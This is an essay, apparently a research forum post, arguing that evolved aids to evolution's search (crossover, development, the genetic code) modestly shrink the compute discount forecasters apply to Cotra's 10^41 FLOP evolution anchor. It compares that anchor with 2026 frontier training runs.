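Conclusion: engineers should expect a smaller efficiency discount than these people propose.

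The evidence that these aids made evolution's search efficient is strong for some and weak for others. Recombination can make a large difference, the layout of the genetic code probably makes a small one, and nobody has measured how much developmental toolkits speed up the evolution of a whole animal. Even if all of them helped a lot, concluding that the discount should be smaller requires more care than it seems to.

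### What the total already includes

The figure of 10^41 FLOP is very uncertain, mostly for reasons unrelated to evolvability. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Janvi, 2024) collects the criticisms of it, which don't include evolvability, and describes how each would change it. Several concern the environment. Evolution tested animals in a physical world that already existed, whereas an engineer might have to simulate one. Estimates of the extra computation range from a negligible amount to enough to bring the total to 10^60 FLOP, for simulating the whole Earth at the level of molecules. Ege Erdil would add up to six orders of magnitude because we would observe that intelligence had evolved on our planet however unlikely that was. One criticism, that evolutionary algorithms are inefficient, would lower the figure, but Janvi doesn't say by how many orders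 of magnitude.

Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP needs no correction for evolved evolvability, because it covers the computation evolution used with these aids already working. The worms in her calculation had the genetic code, regulated genes and, in most species, sex. The total would be the same whether sex made evolution ten times as fast or 10,000 times.

Evolvability doesn't directly change the engineer's side of the discount either. It matters only because nobody knows how much computation an engineer would need, and one way to guess is to ask what an engineer could have done better than evolution. A forecaster who knows about the evolved aids to search will find less to improve than one who believes that evolution searched at random. Someone who estimates the engineer's computation another way, such as from how much data neural networks of different sizes need, can ignore evolvability.

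The argument depends more than it appears to on its premise about why people expect a large discount. It applies to forecasters who picture evolution as cruder than it was, but not to those who already compared engineers with evolution as it really happened.

### Counting crossover twice

A forecaster can easily count the benefit of recombination twice, because the estimate of evolution's computation already includes it. Suppose a forecaster reads that recombination made MacKay's model population evolve about 4,000 times as fast, rounds this to 10^4, and lowers the estimate from 10^41 to 10^37 FLOP because engineers can use crossover too. But the animals whose neurons make up the 10^41 were already using crossover. If it reduced the computation by a factor of 10^4 in nature, evolution would have needed 10^45 FLOP without it, and applying the reduction to that number gives 10^41.

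| Search | Computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Evolution without crossover (hypothetical) | 10^45 |
| Evolution as it happened | 10^41 |
| Engineer's copy of evolution without crossover | 10^45 |
| Engineer's copy of evolution with crossover | 10^41 |
| Engineer's copy with crossover and a thousandfold less of some other waste | 10^38 |

An engineer who adds crossover has only caught up with nature. (The factor of 10^4 is generous in any case, since it comes from an idealised model and counts generations.)

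A program that did crossover better than animals do would need less compute. It could shuffle every gene independently, whereas chromosomes pass on long stretches of DNA intact. It also wouldn't have to produce males, which could make the search up to twice as efficient. If improvements like these made the search ten times as efficient, the forecaster could fairly lower the estimate by one order of magnitude, to 10^40 FLOP.

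It would also be a mistake to raise the estimate from 10^41 to 10^45 FLOP because evolution searched efficiently, unless the engineer left out crossover and had nothing to replace it. Engineers are unlikely to lack crossover, but they could lack other evolved aids that they don't know how to copy. If animal development makes useful variation 1,000 times as common as it is in an engineer's simulation, and the two searches are otherwise the same, the simulation would need 10^44 FLOP. Evolvability can therefore do more than shrink the discount, since an engineer who lacked the evolved aids and had no better methods could need more computation than nature did.

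### Which kinds of waste the evolved aids reduce

Natural selection wasted effort in many ways, and better variation reduces only some of that waste. A more efficient search therefore leaves less to save only in the kinds of waste that the evolved aids reduced.

| Source of waste | Who names it | Do evolved aids reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating mutations that are reliably lethal | Shulman and Bostrom | Partly |
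| Ignoring similarities between mutations | Shulman and Bostrom | Partly |
| Getting stuck on local peaks | Shulman and Bostrom | Sometimes |
| Selecting for traits unrelated to intelligence | Shulman and Bostrom | No |
| Populations larger than the search needs | Cotra | Hardly |
| Noise in reproductive success | Cotra | No |

Avoiding lethal mutations would save little of Cotra's total. An embryo that dies before it has neurons performs no neural computation, so it adds to the 10^41 FLOP only through its parents' effort. Even if nine trials in ten were lethal and every lethal mutant lived long enough to count in full, avoiding them all would reduce the total only by a factor of ten. By the same reasoning, stable proteins and an error-tolerant genetic code can't have saved evolution much of this computation, though they may have helped it in other ways.

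The complaint that evolution ignores similarities between mutations is more serious, and evolvability is a better answer to it. Cells keep no record of which mutations have worked before, but in simulations by Kounios and colleagues, gene networks came to store which traits go well together. In real animals, when a mutation lengthens a bone, the muscles, nerves and blood vessels grow to fit it. Development already makes some use of the regularities that an engineer would hope to exploit.

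A rough calculation shows how this could shrink a discount. Wilf and Ewens guess that one in 10,000 mutations in functional DNA is beneficial. An engineer whose every proposal was beneficial would need 10,000 times fewer proposals, a reduction of four orders of magnitude. Suppose, purely for illustration, that without the evolved aids only one mutation in a million would have been beneficial (I know of no measurement of this number). A forecaster who forgot about the aids would expect a reduction of up to six orders of magnitude, when only four are available.

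Neither figure is a strict limit, because an engineer may also make each step larger. A language model that repairs five bugs at once can cross a valley that single mutations can't. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) gives the freely rotating wheel as an example from nature. One turns inside ATP synthase, a molecular machine that cells use to store energy. Wheels are efficient, but evolution has produced them only a handful of times because the intermediate forms are hard to find, especially in organs that have to grow from tissue. An engineer can imagine the finished wheel and build towards it. Neutral networks and changing environments sometimes help a population leave a local peak, but they don't let it aim at a design that no ancestor has had.

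The remaining sources of waste have little to do with variation. Shulman and Bostrom point out that engineers can run computers on electricity, so they don't have to reinvent the molecules that supply cells with energy, whose evolution may have taken up a large part of all the selection on Earth. Natural selection also doesn't consistently favour intelligence. Larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, and in a very deadly environment an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. An engineer can choose a test that always rewards reasoning. Modular development makes it easier to enlarge a brain without harming the liver, but it doesn't determine whether selection favours a larger brain.

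Population size could matter most. If a million times fewer animals than the 10^21 worms in Cotra's calculation could have evolved intelligence in the same time, an engineer would save six orders of magnitude of computation. The smaller population would probably have taken somewhat longer, but perhaps not much longer, because the returns to population size diminish steeply when many mutations are spreading at once. Recombination lets a large population use more of its mutations, which is why the table has "hardly" instead of "no". But neither sex nor development adjusts the number of worms to suit a search for intelligence.

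Noise in selection is similar. Very noisy selection cuts progress in MacKay's model to a tenth, and an engineer who can measure the relevant ability accurately gets that factor of ten back, however good the mutations are.

With these illustrative numbers, a forecaster who forgot about the evolved aids might claim a discount of 13 orders of magnitude (six for smaller populations, one for cleaner tests and six for better variation) and estimate 10^28 FLOP. Correcting the saving from better variation to four orders gives a discount of 11 and an estimate of 10^30 FLOP. The correction raises the estimate by a factor of 100, but most of the discount remains. With real numbers the correction could be bigger or smaller. Shulman and Bostrom couldn't find a basis for estimating even the total saving, so there is no reliable way to say what share of it depends on variation.

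### The search that came before neurons

Cotra starts counting at the first neurons, about 600 million years ago, so the anchor leaves out the search that found several older aids. Bacteria and animals share the genetic code, apart from small variations, so it must have existed before their lineages split. Both also regulate their genes with proteins that attach to DNA. Plants, fungi and animals all include species that make eggs, sperm or their equivalents with the same basic machinery, so sex very probably predates animals too.

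Shulman and Bostrom cite two views relevant to whether this matters. In 2008 the AI researcher Shane Legg noted that nervous systems are less than a billion years old, which he took as a reason to think humans could repeat evolution's progress with much less time and computation. Eric Baum's 2004 argument about the organisation of the genome points the other way, because it implies that evolution did some of the important work before neurons existed.

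The earlier work could be enormous if we counted all of it. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate of 4 to 6 × 10^30 prokaryotes (bacteria and similar simple cells) alive today. Suppose there were about as many throughout the 2.4 billion years or more (about 8 × 10^16 seconds) between the origin of the genetic code and the first neurons. If simulating one cell took one operation per second, which is far too low to be realistic, the total would be about 4 × 10^47 FLOP. Even one operation per cell every six weeks would match the whole evolution anchor.

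But most of those cells were not contributing to the invention of sex or the genetic code, and an engineer who can supply crossover and a workable code doesn't have to repeat the search that produced them. Adding that search to evolution's total raises the discount by the same amount, so the engineer's own computation doesn't change. The engineer needs more computation only if one of these aids has to be evolved again, and then possibly much more, since evolving a genetic code from scratch would mean simulating chemistry.

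How long evolution took to produce something is also a poor guide to how difficult it was. Yudkowsky explains this with lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which takes longer than that on average. Most fail. The few who succeed typically opened the locks at times scattered through the five hours, and a lock that takes 100 hours on average won't have taken them noticeably longer than one that takes ten. We are like the successful lockpickers, because we could only exist if every necessary step had happened. Complex cells and multicellular bodies, which each took about a billion years, are plausible hard steps on this view. Yudkowsky adds that engineers don't seem to have had comparable difficulty making complex things with complex parts.

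Some of the features that help evolution search arose after neurons did. The early embryo of a vertebrate has perhaps 200 compartments with their own combinations of active control genes, and this arrangement evolved after nervous systems existed, so Cotra's total includes the search for it. Her baseline is a simulation that begins with something like a randomly connected net of a few dozen nerve cells, so an engineer who followed it could also evolve better rules of growth within the 10^41 FLOP. This holds only if those rules can evolve in the simulation. If each gene set the strength of one connection, as in some of the simulations of learning networks, the search would lack an aid that nature had from the start.

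### How many improvements there were

Yudkowsky thinks that evolution improved its own search only a few times, and in simple ways. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* separates an object level from a meta level. The object level is what evolution designs, such as cats and butterflies, and the meta level is the process that designs them, through mutation, recombination and reproduction. A cat is immensely more complicated than that process. On his account, genes hardly ever improve natural selection itself, and the exceptions are a "tiny handful" that includes sex, cells and DNA.

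He agrees that these exceptions were important, and thinks biologists divide the history of life into epochs around them. But he argues that they had such large effects because natural selection began as an accident and was extremely inefficient, so even simple ideas helped. A good programmer would need no more than ten minutes to think of bundling genes together or randomly recombining groups of them. If he is right, engineers should hardly worry about evolvability.

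MacKay's result is a partial reply, because a rule that takes only a few lines to write made his model population evolve thousands of times as fast. Anyone who judged evolution's efficiency by the number or complexity of its improvements to its own search would badly underestimate it. However, the result also supports Yudkowsky's view that engineers can catch up, because such a short rule is easy to copy.

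The genotype-phenotype map is a harder case for him. He calls natural selection a protected interpreter, meaning that it runs in the background while species evolve and their evolution doesn't rewrite it. But the rules by which an embryo grows are part of the cat, which puts them at the object level, and they also affect the search by determining which new cats a mutation can produce. Evolution has been changing these rules for as long as there have been embryos, in many small steps rather than a handful of epochs. Researchers watched a small example of this in the *Pseudomonas* switch, where a stretch of an ordinary gene became a mechanism for producing the mutations its lineage needed.

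Yudkowsky could answer that all this is still object-level change, and he does say that each adaptation opens the way to others. The disagreement would then be partly about words. But if object-level changes can make the search more efficient, the short list of meta-level inventions doesn't show that the search stayed crude. These changes also include a vertebrate's rules of development, which a programmer would not come up with in ten minutes.

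This also weakens a broader argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Yudkowsky holds that engineering a given level of intelligence should never be harder than evolving it, because engineers have foresight, can reason backwards from a goal and can learn abstractions. He grants that evolution has a head start of hundreds of millions of years, but finds this less intimidating because evolution works so slowly. By his formula, a gene with a 3% advantage takes 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000.

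He compares human engineers with point mutation, random recombination and statistical selection. That list leaves out development, which can turn one point mutation into a larger brain region with its own blood supply. A human engineer has foresight but, so far, no equally good set of rules for growing brains, so it isn't obvious that the engineer is ahead at every stage. I think his claim is still likely to be true overall, though less certain than it would be if evolution had only random changes and selection. Engineers don't have to follow evolution's route, and he notes that if they got stuck below the level of a mouse, they could study actual mice.

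### Why Cotra left her estimate where it was

Cotra's central estimate includes no discount, so a forecaster has none to shrink. She multiplied evolution's total by a range of possible factors with a median of one and a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, skewed towards savings. In her view, then, an engineer might well save many orders of magnitude, but is as likely to need more than evolution's total as less.

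She did this although she thought some ways of improving on evolution were fairly straightforward. She wanted to keep things simple and to keep the anchor above her 10^38 FLOP estimate for a large neural network. She also said her count had missed computation in the DNA of early animals and in the precursors of neurons, and she called leaving the estimate alone "an easy fudge" to make up for these omissions. She expected some machine-learning researchers to argue that even evolution's total would be too small.

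None of these reasons concerns the quality of evolution's variation. The fudge is the least satisfying, because the omitted computation and the available savings would cancel out only by luck. Evolvability gives her choice some further support because it removes one reason to lower the estimate substantially. It doesn't justify a discount of exactly zero, since it has no bearing on the oversized populations or the noise. It should mainly affect the tail of her distribution, where a forecaster has to judge how likely savings of ten orders of magnitude or more are.

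What evolution passed on does affect another of Cotra's estimates, the lifetime anchor, which starts from the computation one human brain performs while growing up, about 10^24 FLOP over 32 years. Cotra raised this estimate by three orders of magnitude. One of her reasons was that babies may be born with expectations about faces, language and physical objects that help them learn, and engineers would have to build these in or have the model learn them. Forecasters should likewise treat any evolved aid that is hard to copy as something engineers may lack and have to supply.

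Either way, moving the evolution anchor by two orders of magnitude has little effect on Cotra's overall forecast, because she gave the anchor a weight of 10% and put about 80% on hypotheses that require less computation. The change matters more to people who use the anchor as an upper limit. Cotra thought there was a 90% chance that the amount of computation in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough. A forecaster who thinks engineers would lack some of evolution's aids should be a little less confident of that.

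### Current models and the text they learn from

The largest models of 2026 look like strong evidence for an enormous discount. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) repeats a *New York Times* figure of nearly an octillion calculations, about 10^27 FLOP, for training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI put xAI's Grok 4, which it listed earlier in the year as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Some very capable models used less compute. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that this includes the reinforcement learning done after the main stage of training. A reply in the same forum thread points out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more.

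Evolution's 10^41 FLOP is 10^14 times the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra. At Cotra's rate of 10^25 FLOP per second, animal nervous systems perform that much computation in under two minutes. Epoch AI estimates that training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Even at that pace, training runs would take another 20 years to reach 10^41 FLOP. If we treat such a model as a fair equivalent of what evolution produced, the discount is already 14 orders of magnitude, and a correction of two orders for evolvability looks minor.

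However, these models did not start where evolution started. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to compress the information in text, and reinforcement learning then teaches it tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. People with brains that had already evolved wrote most of the text, and it contains the results of their own searches.

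We can put rough numbers on this inheritance. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion word fragments, which Cotra equates to about 100 human lifetimes of reading. If people typed that text at one fragment per second, and their brains performed 10^15 FLOP per second, the typing alone would have taken about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, not counting any thinking they did beforehand. That is roughly 1,000 times as much as OpenAI used to train the model.

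A more generous allowance would include every thought anyone has ever had. About 100 billion people have been born. At 10^24 FLOP each, which is too much for the many who died young, human brains have performed about 10^35 FLOP in total. If we counted all of it toward a model's compute, the total would still be six orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. But those people could think and write only because evolution had given them brains, and if we counted that evolution too, the total would return to 10^41 FLOP and there would be no discount.

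The discount we infer from current models can be anything from zero to 14 orders of magnitude, depending on how much of their inheritance we count as part of the computation they needed. To predict what engineers can build, we need not count any of it, because the text already exists and they can use it. The full 14 orders then apply, but the evolution anchor becomes largely irrelevant, since engineers are solving an easier problem than evolution did. To judge whether engineers search more efficiently than evolution, we have to set aside most of the discount. Reinforcement learning is somewhat closer to a fair comparison, because the model improves by trying things and getting scores, but pretraining has already given it a great deal of information about which attempts are worth making.

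A cleaner test would be to train an agent in a simulated world, with no human data, and measure how much computation it needed to reach the general abilities of a mouse. The agent would need its own source of useful variation or some better way to learn, and engineers would learn how much of evolution's 10^41 FLOP they could avoid.
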